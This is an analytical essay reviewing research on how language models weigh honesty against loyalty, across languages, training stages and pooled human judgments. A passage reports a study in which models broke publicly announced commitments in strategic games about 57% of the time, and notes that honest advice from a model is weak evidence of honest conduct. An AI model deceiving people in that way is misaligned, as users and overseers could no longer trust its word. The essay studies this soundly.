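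The researchers also worry that giving loyalty so little weight may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective", since many people, including in parts of East and South Asia, think that duties depend on relationships. This may be true of Miller and Bersoff's Indian participants, but it fits less well with the Japanese participants who were more willing than Americans to report someone close to them.

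The models' answers about themselves are also hard to interpret, because a model has no friends. In the prompt, the offender is the witness's friend, and the question is whether "you" report him. A model could answer as the witness or as an AI system that owes the burglar nothing. In the second case, loyalty would not affect its answer, even if it gives loyalty a lot of weight in general. Answers to the question about what is right don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of how the models weigh honesty against loyalty.

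DeepSeek-V3.1 may have had trouble with the role. It gave no usable answer to 18% of the questions about what it would do, but to fewer than 1% of the others. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical faults, but most such faults should have affected all three questions about equally.

### Reporting a friend and lying for him

A witness can keep quiet about the burglary without deceiving anyone or betraying a friend, so the simple scheme with a weight *w* for honesty would always favour silence. Models that favour reporting must give weight to something the scheme leaves out, such as justice for the victim.

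Reporting a friend unasked goes further than refusing to lie for him in court. Huang's upright son would refuse to lie but would not report unasked. A model that tells a witness to report his best friend would therefore probably also tell the passenger not to swear that the driver was going 20.

With a yes-or-no format, we can't tell whether a yes means that the witness must report his friend or that he may choose whether to, the kind of difference that Miller and Bersoff found between Indians and Americans. The format also excludes answers in between, such as giving the friend a week to turn himself in.

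To compare the models with people, the researchers had only four annotators judge whether someone *should* report the crime in each of 80 scenarios. The annotators were unanimous in 61% of them. The researchers describe the annotators as hired in one part of the paper and as members of the research team in another. The models' predictions of whether people *do* report the crimes put the scenarios in much the same order as the annotators' judgments, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94. But people's answers to these two questions often differ, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate.

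The researchers also counted moral words in the models' reasons, using a dictionary that sorts words by the value they express. Loyalty words were more common when the model predicted what people do, and they became more common as the relationship to the offender got closer. Some of the second effect comes from the dictionary, which counts "family" as a loyalty word, so a model that wrote "report him even though he is family" would raise the loyalty count. A method that rates whole passages instead of counting words gave similar results.

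### Truth against loyalty

An older test, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), did set truth against loyalty, as one of four pairs of conflicting values. Two language models wrote 1,730 dilemmas, and 20 models answered them. The researchers asked about each dilemma in four ways, presenting the two acts in both orders and asking either which act to choose or whether one was better than the other. They counted only the dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer all four times. In the truth-against-loyalty dilemmas that remained, the models chose truth about 93% of the time, a stronger preference than they showed for any of the other three pairs.

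The figure would be lower if it included dilemmas where the models' answers varied. Even the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same answer all four times in only 83% of dilemmas, and the researchers excluded the least consistent models. If a model was consistent on 80% of the truth dilemmas and chose truth in 93% of those, it would reliably choose truth in about 75% of all truth dilemmas, which is still a clear preference.

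The 93% also depends on what counts as truth in these dilemmas. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can keep his secret, or she can confront him and urge him to tell his wife. Confronting him counts as truth, though she doesn't report him to anybody. Huang's upright son does something similar when he remonstrates with his father. If many of the dilemmas are like this one, part of the 93% comes from models choosing a compromise that a loyal sister could also choose.

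The larger models mostly kept their choices when the researchers added a bad outcome to the chosen act and a good outcome to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its answer in under 6% of all dilemmas, while the much smaller Mistral-7B did so in 21%. For most models, the stated outcomes affected choices between truth and loyalty less than choices between other values.

Small models can be much less consistent when the question itself changes. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small open models three versions of the same scenario and asked them to reason within one ethical school, such as deontology. They translated the answers into logical statements and found that up to 78% of pairs contradicted each other, depending on the school and the scenario. Some of the contradictions may come from real differences between the versions or from the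 translation, which AI agents and human annotators did together. But one yes or no from a small model is poor evidence of how it will answer the next person.

Newer stories about honesty and loyalty include one in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which mainly compares languages. In the story, a friend asks you to say nothing about his serious error at work. Other recent work sets honesty against money instead of loyalty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models what someone should do when, for example, a manager praises him for a teammate's analysis and correcting the mistake would cost him a raise of $1,000 to $100,000.

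When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and they tended to choose it less often as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning before answering made them more honest. Rewording the question often changed a dishonest answer to an honest one, but seldom made an honest answer dishonest.

An earlier experiment found almost the opposite. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), models chose among 30 statements, some of them false but useful to the listener. Most models lied more when they reasoned step by step, and a much larger share of those lies were helpful.

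Models changed a lot between 2024 and 2026, and that may be the whole explanation. But the lies also differ, since the man who accepts praise for a teammate's work benefits from his own dishonesty, whereas in the 2024 experiment a lie could benefit the listener. Perhaps reasoning leads models to give more weight to other people's interests, which would reduce selfish lies and increase kind ones. If so, its effect on a model's answer to the passenger dilemma is hard to predict, because that lie helps the friend and wrongs the pedestrian.

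### Why loyalty might score low

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. The models were more lenient than the Americans about disloyalty, and the gap was larger than for any other value. They were also more lenient about disobeying authority and violating sanctity, but stricter about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty. For nearly every developer, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the Americans' ratings.

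Kirgis suggests that loyalty may score low because it so often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he leaves this for others to test. The hypothesis fits one of his examples, an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The employee is disloyal, but what he says is presumably true. Researchers could have models and people judge cases like this one and cases where the disloyalty involves deception, such as an employee who secretly works for a competitor. If the hypothesis is right, the models should be more lenient than people about the truthful employee but not about the deceptive one.

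Honesty can't explain the whole pattern, though. In another description, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. She isn't being honest, yet the models were also lenient about this kind of disobedience. The models may give more weight than most Americans do to harm and fairness, and less to everything else. If so, honesty would explain at most why the gap is largest for loyalty. Loyalty to a company also differs from loyalty to a friend, and a model could judge disloyalty to a company leniently and disloyalty to a friend harshly.

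Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rank five values. All eight ranked care and fairness in the top two. Six ranked loyalty third and two fourth. Their answers described loyalty as good for sustaining cooperation but bad when it protects wrongdoing, as it does in the passenger dilemma.

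The models don't always put rules first. When pressed, all eight said that Heinz would be justified in stealing the drug for his dying wife. Neuman and colleagues suggest varying the story so that he steals for a stranger in one version and for a relative in another. If the models approved of both thefts equally, they would be excusing the theft because it saves a life, not because Heinz is helping his wife.

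### Which stage of training produces the tilt

The models could have learned to put truth or justice before loyalty in pretraining, perhaps because more writers condemn perjury than defend it. They could also have learned it in post-training. Neuman and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell which by studying commercial models, because they can't separate the two stages.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* therefore also tested OLMo, a family of open models, in two sizes. At each size, it compared a variant trained to follow instructions with one trained to reason at length. The four variants differed a great deal.

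| Question | Lowest share of yes answers | Highest share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report? | 58% | 99% |
| Do people report? | 11% | 78% |
| Do you report? | 53% | 99% |

When asked what it would do, only one of the four variants chose reporting more than 90% of the time. The other three chose it between 53% and 61% of the time, so the very high rates among the six main models are not typical of all models. Each variant's answer about itself was still closer to its answer about what is right than to its prediction about people.

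The researchers conclude that post-training and model size affect how far "should" and "would" diverge. They didn't include a model that had only been pretrained, because such models don't follow instructions reliably enough. The comparison can therefore show that different kinds of post-training are associated with different answers, but not whether pretraining had already biased the model against loyalty.

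In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions, using the models' internal activity rather than their answers. They recorded this activity while a model read short stories about, say, disloyalty, and subtracted the average for other stories. The difference gives a direction inside the model that should correspond to loyalty. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along this direction than a comparison set.

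After pretraining alone, the labelled posts did lie further along for all five values in all seven models, though loyalty stood out least clearly. The effects of post-training varied by model family. It sharpened care in a small Llama model and sanctity in a Mistral model, but blurred all five values in a small Qwen model.

So models can recognise loyalty before post-training, but that doesn't mean they give it weight. Yu and colleagues also found that pushing a model's activity along one of these directions nearly always changed its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way, so the directions do have some influence. But the questionnaire covers each value separately, so it doesn't show which value a model would favour when two conflict.

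The steps of post-training may not matter equally. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined the positions that models take on topics such as abortion. Models acquired these positions in supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation, which then trains them towards the answers that raters prefer, hardly changed the positions. If models learn a position on honesty and loyalty in the same way, the example answers matter most, and gaps in them could push a model towards one side without the developer intending it. But the study used two popular public datasets for preference optimisation, and a company that asked its raters to compare answers about lying for a friend might get a larger effect.

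Post-training doesn't always make a model's judgments more impartial or rule-bound. People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, even when the person acting cared equally little about both. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Llama, Mistral and Gemma models showed this bias more strongly after fine-tuning than before.

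The best test would give the passenger dilemma to the same model after each stage of its training. A model that has only been pretrained may not answer a questionnaire, but it can continue a story. Researchers could therefore start a story about a witness on his way to court and have the model write his testimony. This would show what the model predicts such a witness would do, but not which choice it would label as right.

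### What a written rule can settle

Developers can write down how much loyalty should count instead of relying only on examples. Anthropic publishes principles for its models in a constitution, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec. The ten cases in the first section left the passenger dilemma open, but a written principle that truth comes before loyalty would settle it without another example.

Some evidence suggests that models follow a statement of which value matters more better than they follow examples. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh told models that the value they had originally passed over was the more important of the two. Across the four kinds of dilemma, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 83% of its choices and GPT-4o changed 71%. When the researchers instead showed the models up to ten examples of choices that favoured the value, Claude changed at most 44% and GPT-4o at most 40%. In dilemmas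 between truth and loyalty, the models almost always followed the stated priority, so their strong preference for truth was easy to reverse.

Those rules were in the prompt. Training a model on a rule is a different process, but Del Pinal and colleagues found with their four constitutions that it can also work, at least for general outlooks.

A developer who adopts a short rule such as "Truth comes before loyalty" would still have to specify how it applies to particular cases. These include whether the son in the *Analects* may keep quiet about the sheep his father stole or has to go to the magistrate, and whether the rule holds when a murderer comes to the door looking for a friend. Even a rule that settles what the model will do may not be the right one.

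### A model's own honesty and its advice

The rule also has to specify whose honesty it covers. A model that never lies could still advise other people to lie, for example if the passenger himself asked it for help before going to court.

| What the model does | Does it deceive the passenger? | Does it support the perjury? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerely advises him to refuse | No | No |
| Sincerely advises him to swear to 20 | No | Yes |
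| Writes the false statement he asks for | No | Yes |
| Invents a traffic camera to scare him out of lying | Yes | No |

A rule against lying to users would forbid only the invented camera. To stop the model from supporting the perjury, the developer also needs a rule about advice and assistance. That rule is harder to write, because novelists and actors also ask for false statements, and some people who want help with a lie are hiding from someone dangerous.

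Most of the tests above concern judgments or advice about what a person should do. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues say they measured recommendations because these are easier to control, and acknowledge that recommendations don't show what a model would do under stress.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct. Nine models played strategic games in which the prompt said that the model had publicly announced a certain move. The models broke their word in about 57% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models that recommended honesty more often after reasoning.

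These figures probably overstate how readily the models would deceive someone in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to maximise their own outcome and they hadn't chosen to make the announcement. But the results show that a model's good advice about honesty is weak evidence that it will act honestly.

The evidence about loyalty has a similar gap. The closest thing a model has to a friend is the user, whom its developer has trained it to help. A model that always tells imaginary witnesses to report their best friends might still write a false statement for a user who needs one.

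## Tests of models in several languages and for several countries

Researchers have mostly tested models on honesty and loyalty in English, and the models usually sided with honesty. A South Korean would probably describe the passenger dilemma in Korean, and she might get a different answer than she would in English. If she also asked what most South Koreans would say, the model could correctly predict that they would side with the friend, as 63% of Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's South Korean respondents did, and still advise her to refuse to lie for him.

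Whether a model's verdict changes with the language and whether the model knows what people in each country think need separate tests. A model may know these views very well and still give the same verdict in every language, or it may change its verdict with the language and be wrong about every country.

### Nine languages and a traffic policeman

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, by Nattavudh Powdthavee of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is the most direct test of whether verdicts change. He hypothesizes that people who have to deal with corrupt officials write about how they cope, and that a model trained on their writing might therefore be more tolerant of a bribe when asked about it in their language. This resembles the argument that people share one idea of goodness but live in different circumstances.

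Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, read short stories in Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable a person's decision was. Fifteen stories involved institutions. In one, a policeman invents a traffic offence and the driver pays him to drop it. The other nine were controls about private life, which Powdthavee chose assuming that the right answer doesn't depend on how well institutions work.

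Three of the controls set loyalty against honesty. In the second study, the person in these stories learns that a friend has hurt an acquaintance, that a friend has made a serious mistake at work, or that a mutual friend's partner is hiding something important. Each time the person says nothing. So the stories test whether a model approves of keeping quiet, which even Huang's upright son may do, not whether it approves of lying.

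For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages. A standard deviation of 0.2 means a typical language's average was about 0.2 points from the overall average.

He predicted a larger spread for the institutional stories than for the controls. The first study, with 48,128 ratings, showed no sign of this effect, as the spread averaged 0.188 for the institutional stories and 0.200 for the controls. The language of the prompt explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings, and differences between languages didn't reliably follow differences in the quality of institutions.

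Powdthavee doesn't report a separate spread for the three loyalty stories, though anyone could calculate it from his public ratings. The effect sizes he gives for the second study imply that the nine controls together had an average spread of about 0.10. Unless the loyalty stories were very unlike the other controls, changing the language moved their ratings by only a fraction of a point. For a rough comparison, Americans and Japanese in Baldwin and colleagues' study differed by nearly a point on a six-point scale when they imagined a close offender.

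The spread could hide some changes because each average combines six models. If Hindi made one model more lenient and another stricter, the two changes would cancel out.

### Leaving the corruption unclear

Powdthavee suspected that his first study had been too explicit. If an official in a story is plainly corrupt, the topic may trigger an answer that post-training has made the same in every language. For the second study, he rewrote the institutional stories so that the reader couldn't tell how well the institutions worked. In the explicit version, the driver knows that people who contest such charges rarely succeed, whereas in the ambiguous version some succeed and others don't.

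The main preregistered prediction was that the ambiguous stories would vary more between languages than the explicit ones. They did, but the difference was not significant (p = .086). A secondary comparison, between the ambiguous stories and the controls, was significant (p = .007).

That second result looks weaker compared with the first study. The averages below for the second study come from the spreads and effect sizes that Powdthavee published.

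| Average spread across languages | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit institutional stories | 0.188 | 0.148 |
| Ambiguous institutional stories | not used | 0.180 |
| Controls | 0.200 | about 0.10 |

The ambiguous stories in the second study varied no more than the explicit ones had in the first, but the controls varied only about half as much as before, which accounts for much of the significant difference. Powdthavee mentions that the stories and model versions differed somewhat between the studies, which may explain the drop.

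The ambiguous stories and the controls differed in other ways. Models rated the decisions in the controls as less acceptable, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to vary. The question after a control named the decision, such as keeping the secret, while the question after an ambiguous story referred only to "the decision described".

Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose countries had more different institutions. He scored each language on corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, and compared all 36 pairs of languages. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation between the difference in institutions and the difference in ratings was 0.158, which could easily be chance (p = .206). When he left out Chinese, it rose to 0.517 (p = .033).

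He left out Chinese after seeing the results. The Danish and Chinese ratings were almost the same although the institutions are very different, and the Chinese and Hindi ratings were far apart although the institutions are similar. He offers two explanations. One comes from Haslett and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models prompted in Mandarin, including Chinese-made ones, answered questions about morality and values more like Western populations than like Chinese people. Telling the models to adopt a Chinese persona changed this only slightly. The other is political censorship. DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models about the institutional stories in Mandarin, but not about the controls.

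Both explanations are plausible, but with only nine languages, dropping the one that fits worst will often improve a correlation a lot. Hindi also fits badly, because its ratings were consistently the most lenient even though Bengali has the worst corruption score. Powdthavee says that the result without Chinese only suggests a hypothesis, which a new study should test with the exclusion specified in advance.

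### Favours for friends, and the missing court

The passenger dilemma doesn't fit either of Powdthavee's categories. Like three of his controls, it is a conflict between loyalty and honesty, but it takes place in a court, and whether the witness should lie may depend on whether the court is fair. One of the controls has some of the same problem, because the person who covers up a friend's mistake at work might reasonably want to know whether the employer disciplines people fairly.

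The institutional stories about favouritism come closer to testing loyalty in one respect, because someone breaks an impartial rule for a person he is close to. The models rated these favours almost identically in Danish and in Bengali. In the ambiguous versions, the spread was 0.040 when a manager hired a relative over a better candidate, the smallest of all fifteen, and 0.047 when an official gave a contract to a friend's company.

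The explicit version of the hiring story adds that loyalty to family is important in the manager's social context. Its spread was 0.158, about four times that of the ambiguous version. Powdthavee's account predicts the opposite, that an explicit cue should make the languages more alike. In a story about a school admission, the spread did fall, from 0.156 in the ambiguous version to 0.043 in the explicit one, so a single story is weak evidence.

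The trusted-court test for Anna and Luis would work for models too. Researchers could give them three versions of the passenger dilemma in each language, one with a fair court, one with a corrupt court, and one that doesn't describe the court. If answers differed between languages only in the last version, the models would probably be assuming different kinds of court in different languages.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

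A model that judges the same story differently in English and Chinese might understand the two versions differently, or it might understand them in the same way but reason differently about them. Li, Kang and De Bie separated these possibilities in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) by giving models a story in English and telling them to reason in Chinese, or the reverse. This was possible because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer.

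The study used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions. Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations of languages. The table shows the share of the Reddit narrators whom two of the models judged to be in the wrong.

| Model | Language of the story | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
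|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Ernie | Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |
| Grok | English | 34.4% | 53.6% |
| Grok | Chinese | 48.4% | 28.8% |

The researchers measure the effect of the reasoning language by keeping the story's language fixed, taking the difference between the two columns, and averaging it over English and Chinese stories. For Ernie, the differences are 21.2 and 26.5 points, which average about 24. The effect of the story's language is the average difference between the two rows, which is under 3 points for Ernie. So Ernie is much more lenient when it reasons in Chinese, whatever language the story is in.

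Grok behaved quite differently. Both of its averages were 19.4 points, and it was harshest when the two languages didn't match. Neither English nor Chinese alone made it harsh, so the results don't show that Grok has a separate morality for each language.

Li and colleagues report that, across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts on the Reddit stories by 7.16 points, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points. Applying the same formula to the rates they print for each model gives 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese stories. The reasoning language still has the larger effect on both sets, but it isn't certain that its effect is twice as large as that of the story's language.

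But these are net changes. On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. Those caused by the story's language must have gone in both directions and partly cancelled out. A developer who compared only the overall rates would miss many people who got a different answer because of the language they wrote in.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' priorities changed. Five models, including three of the nine being tested, scored each story for considerations such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. The researchers then estimated how strongly each consideration predicted a harsh verdict. The considerations ranked in much the same order across the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models apply the same priorities in Chinese but more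 leniently.

This is some evidence against the idea that a model puts loyalty first in Chinese and something else first in English. But honesty was not among the considerations, so its weight against loyalty could have changed without affecting the ranking. The researchers also describe a case in which a grown-up son's wealthy parents refuse to support his pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model stressed equality and condemned the parents when it reasoned in English, but stressed loyalty and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese.

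Differences other than language may have contributed to the effect. The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the model may have been playing a character. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Translation is a less likely explanation, because the reasoning language still had roughly twice the effect of the story's language when the researchers translated with Google Translate instead of a language model.

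Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, didn't reason in Chinese even when told to. Someone who writes to such a model in Chinese may get a verdict based on reasoning in another language. A study that changes only the language of the prompt, as Powdthavee's did, can't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the language the model reasons in.

A model's verdict can also change within one language. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models often blamed a different person when researchers told a story from another point of view or asked for the explanation before the verdict. Small changes of wording had little effect, and most of the instability was in borderline cases. A translation that subtly shifts the point of view could therefore change a verdict for reasons unrelated to culture. To isolate the effect of language, researchers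 would have to compare the changes caused by translation with those caused by rewording the story in English.

### Predicting what people in a country think

A model whose own verdict is the same everywhere can still help someone who wants to know how a judge in Seoul or a colleague in Caracas sees a matter. To do so, it has to predict what other people think someone should do.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared models' moral judgments with responses to two large surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, including divorce, taking bribes and cheating on taxes. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries answered questions about eight topics, such as drinking alcohol. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation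 of 0.504 with the first survey and 0.618 with the second. Many older or smaller models had correlations near zero or below, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had correlations of −0.329 and −0.602.

These models can be compared only loosely, because GPT-4o gave its predictions as numbers, while the researchers inferred Llama 2's from whether it assigned a higher probability to "ethical" or "unethical". The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly.

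Later models did much better. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, tested 20 models on the same two surveys and had them reason step by step. The highest correlation with the World Values Survey was about 0.90. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but 0.61 for the rest of the world.

A model can get a high correlation, such as 0.90, without correctly predicting how countries differ. Suppose a model makes the same predictions for two countries with the following invented average ratings, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

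| Behaviour | Country A | Country B | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Cheating on taxes | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.75 |
| Divorce | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Across the six pairs of country and behaviour, the predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.91. The model has learned that people everywhere disapprove of stealing more than of divorce, but nothing about how countries A and B differ, which is what someone asking about a particular country wants to know.

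In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the ratings of each behaviour varied from country to country. The variance averaged 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but was between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' predictions. When asked whether people in two countries judged a topic similarly, the models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

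Those models, which included GPT-2 from 2019, all had fewer than a billion parameters, so they are poor evidence about current models. The method is still worth repeating, because it tests something that a high overall correlation can hide.

The survey averages in both of these studies also have a flaw. The World Values Survey uses a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the researchers entered a 0 for anyone who didn't know or didn't answer. They meant to keep missing answers from distorting the averages, but a 0 lowers the average even more than an answer of "never justifiable". If the people who answered in a country averaged 4 and a tenth of the sample didn't answer, the recorded average would be 3.6, and a model that correctly predicted 4 could lose marks.

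Neither survey asks about lying for a friend. Researchers could have a model predict Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's figures for the passenger dilemma, but their book has been in print since the 1990s and the model may have memorized them. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), calls this data contamination, which makes a model look more capable than it is. For a fair test, researchers would need to collect new answers from people in several countries and keep them unpublished until the models had made their predictions.

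### Why a language is not a culture

A model's answers in Hindi don't necessarily show what it has learned about Indian morality, because a language doesn't correspond to a single set of moral views. In Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's data, respondents in countries where English is an official or main language answered the passenger dilemma very differently. The universalist share was 93% in the United States, 73% in Nigeria, 69% in Singapore and 54% in India, so a model that gives one answer in English can't match all four countries.

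Powdthavee's measure of institutions has the same problem, because it gives each language a single score. On the corruption index, where a higher score means less corruption, Hindi gets 38 and Bengali 23. But tens of millions of Bengali speakers live in India, under the same national government and supreme court as Hindi speakers. If living with corrupt institutions affects a language, the Bengali text a model learns from reflects the institutions of at least two countries.

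Text on a website may come from more places than its language suggests. Li and colleagues note that in late 2024, Reddit had more daily users outside the United States than inside it. They use Reddit verdicts as a mainly Western standard, which is reasonable for that forum, but the verdicts aren't a sample of American opinion. People who argue online about strangers' family quarrels are also unlikely to be typical of any country.

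Languages also contribute very unequal amounts of text. Powdthavee says his six models were trained mainly on English, and Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that English-heavy training tilts models towards Western values, perhaps even when people use them in other languages. A model may then answer in Swahili with views it learned mostly from English. Adding languages doesn't necessarily solve this. BLOOM, one of the small models in the survey studies, was trained on 46 languages and was no better at reproducing differences between countries than models trained on English alone. We also can't tell from the number of languages how much text there was in each, or how much of it was translated from English.

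Even when a model's verdicts vary with the language, they may not match those of the people who speak it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models judged dilemmas about self-driving cars and agreed well with people's choices in some languages but poorly in others. Larger models came close to people's average preferences, but they chose the more popular option almost every time, while people were more divided. If a model did this with Miller and Bersoff's wedding story, it would nearly always tell an American to leave the ticket, although 46% of American adults thought the man should take it.

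Bilingual people show most clearly why language and culture need separating. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which people judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often putting more weight on the consequences. Switching languages didn't change these people's upbringing, so a change in a model's verdict between languages doesn't by itself show that the model has switched to another culture's values.

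Mixing conditions, as Li and colleagues did, could help here too. Researchers could set the passenger dilemma in Chicago and in Mumbai, and tell each version in English and in Hindi. If the model's advice changed with the city, it would be responding to what it has learned about the two places, perhaps including their courts. If the advice changed with the language instead, an Indian asking in English about the Mumbai accident would get the same advice as an American asking in English about the Chicago one, but different advice from a neighbour who asked in Hindi.

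## Whether pooling human judgments gives a coherent policy

When a model gives two neighbours in Mumbai different advice because one wrote in Hindi and the other in English, its developer may want a single answer for both. Pooling many people's judgments can produce one, but it may be an answer that hardly anybody holds. Pooled answers to several questions can also contradict one another, even when each person's answers are consistent.

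### Why pretraining doesn't average

A model can learn to predict people's answers without pooling them. Suppose that in stories like the passenger dilemma, the witness tells the court "35" in 60% of cases and "20" in the other 40%. The best prediction gives "35" a probability of 60% and "20" a probability of 40%. A model that predicted the average, 29, would do badly because hardly any witness says 29.

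Clues in the text change these probabilities. For a text *x*, the probability of a lie is

P(lie | *x*) = Σ P(*g* | *x*) × P(lie | *g*, *x*),

where *g* ranges over the kinds of people who might be speaking. Each kind of person has some tendency to lie for a friend, and the text makes it more or less likely that a person of that kind is the witness. A good predictor behaves as if it followed this formula, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the groups.

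If the text contains no clue about the witness, the formula gives the same percentage as an average over all the groups. But once the witness has said 20, the model can infer what sort of man he is and have him explain that his friend needed him, rather than continue with an average person's opinions. So a pretrained model can learn both Fiona's rule and Dominique's, and apply each to the right speaker.

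### Four policies for a divided public

An assistant has to decide how to use these answers when the passenger asks it for advice. Suppose 60% of people think he should refuse to swear that the car was going 20 miles per hour, and 40% think he should swear to it.

| Policy | Advice to the passenger | People who agree with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion | Refuse six times in ten, swear four times in ten | 52% on average |
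| Follow the majority | Always refuse | 60% |
| Compromise | Avoid giving a speed | Unknown, and it may be nobody's first choice |
| Vary by audience | Refuse for some users, swear for others | Up to 100%, if the model knew each user's view |

Sampling answers in proportion to people's judgments reproduces their disagreement. But if people split 60 to 40, a sampled answer pleases 52% of them on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), while the majority answer pleases 60%. Sampling can also give two passengers in the same position opposite advice by chance.

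The compromise is often the worst of the four. The passenger could truthfully tell the court that he can't give an exact speed, and hope the court concludes that the car was going slower than it was. That would be dishonest because he is trying to mislead the court, and it may not save his friend.

### Weighting thirty-one countries

The pooled answer depends on how we weight countries. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's 31 national scores for the passenger dilemma average 71% universalist if each country counts equally, which gives Switzerland as much influence as India. Weighting each country by its current population lowers the figure to 60%. China and India, which have 57% of the people in these countries, account for the whole drop. Without them, the weighted figure would be 72%.

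A model trained on web pages would learn from a different mixture. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, followed by Russian at 6.5%, German at 5.7%, Chinese and Japanese at 5.6% each, and French and Spanish at 4.4% each. *M-GATE* (2026) gives similar shares for the four of these languages that are in its top tier. We can turn the shares into a score by giving English the American figure of 93, Spanish the population-weighted average of the five Spanish-speaking countries in the chart (64), and each other language the figure for its best-known country.

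| Weights | Universalist share |
|---|---|
| Every country equally | 71% |
| Population | 60% |
| Web pages in seven languages | 80% |
| The same, if 90% of the text were English | 90% |

The last row may be closer to what models learn from. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had open models generate 100,000 sequences each and estimated the mix of languages in their training data from the languages of those sequences. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. But Americans don't write all the English on the web. If we gave English the Indian score of 54 instead, the 80% figure would fall to 58%.

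All of these weightings favour refusing to lie, but it is easy to construct one that favours lying. Pooling only the five countries that score below 50%, weighted by population, gives 46%, and those countries have about 1.7 billion people, a third of the total. The answers come from office workers in the 1990s, so none of these figures is a good estimate of what five billion people think today. They do show that pooling "human judgments" involves weights even when the developer doesn't choose any, and that web text gives Americans far more weight than a head count would.

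A majority on one yes-or-no question can't contradict itself. The trouble starts when the policy has to cover more than one case.

### An average that ignores the injury

Fiona and Dominique drew opposite conclusions from the injury being more serious. The following invented figures show how many people would lie in a group that thinks like Fiona and a group that thinks like Dominique.

| | Mild injury | Severe injury |
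|---|---|---|
| Fiona's group | 20% | 5% |
| Dominique's group | 50% | 65% |
| Equal-weight average | 35% | 35% |

Both groups think the injury matters, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that it doesn't. The pooled policy is consistent, but it ignores the injury, so neither group holds it.

When the groups are unequal in size, a severe injury shifts the pooled policy in the direction the larger group prefers. If a share *p* of people are in Fiona's group, the injury changes the pooled willingness to lie by 15 × (1 − 2*p*) percentage points. At *p* = 0.6, that is a fall of 3 points. A developer who recruited a few more people like Dominique would find a rise instead, and might think the result reflected morality rather than who was recruited.

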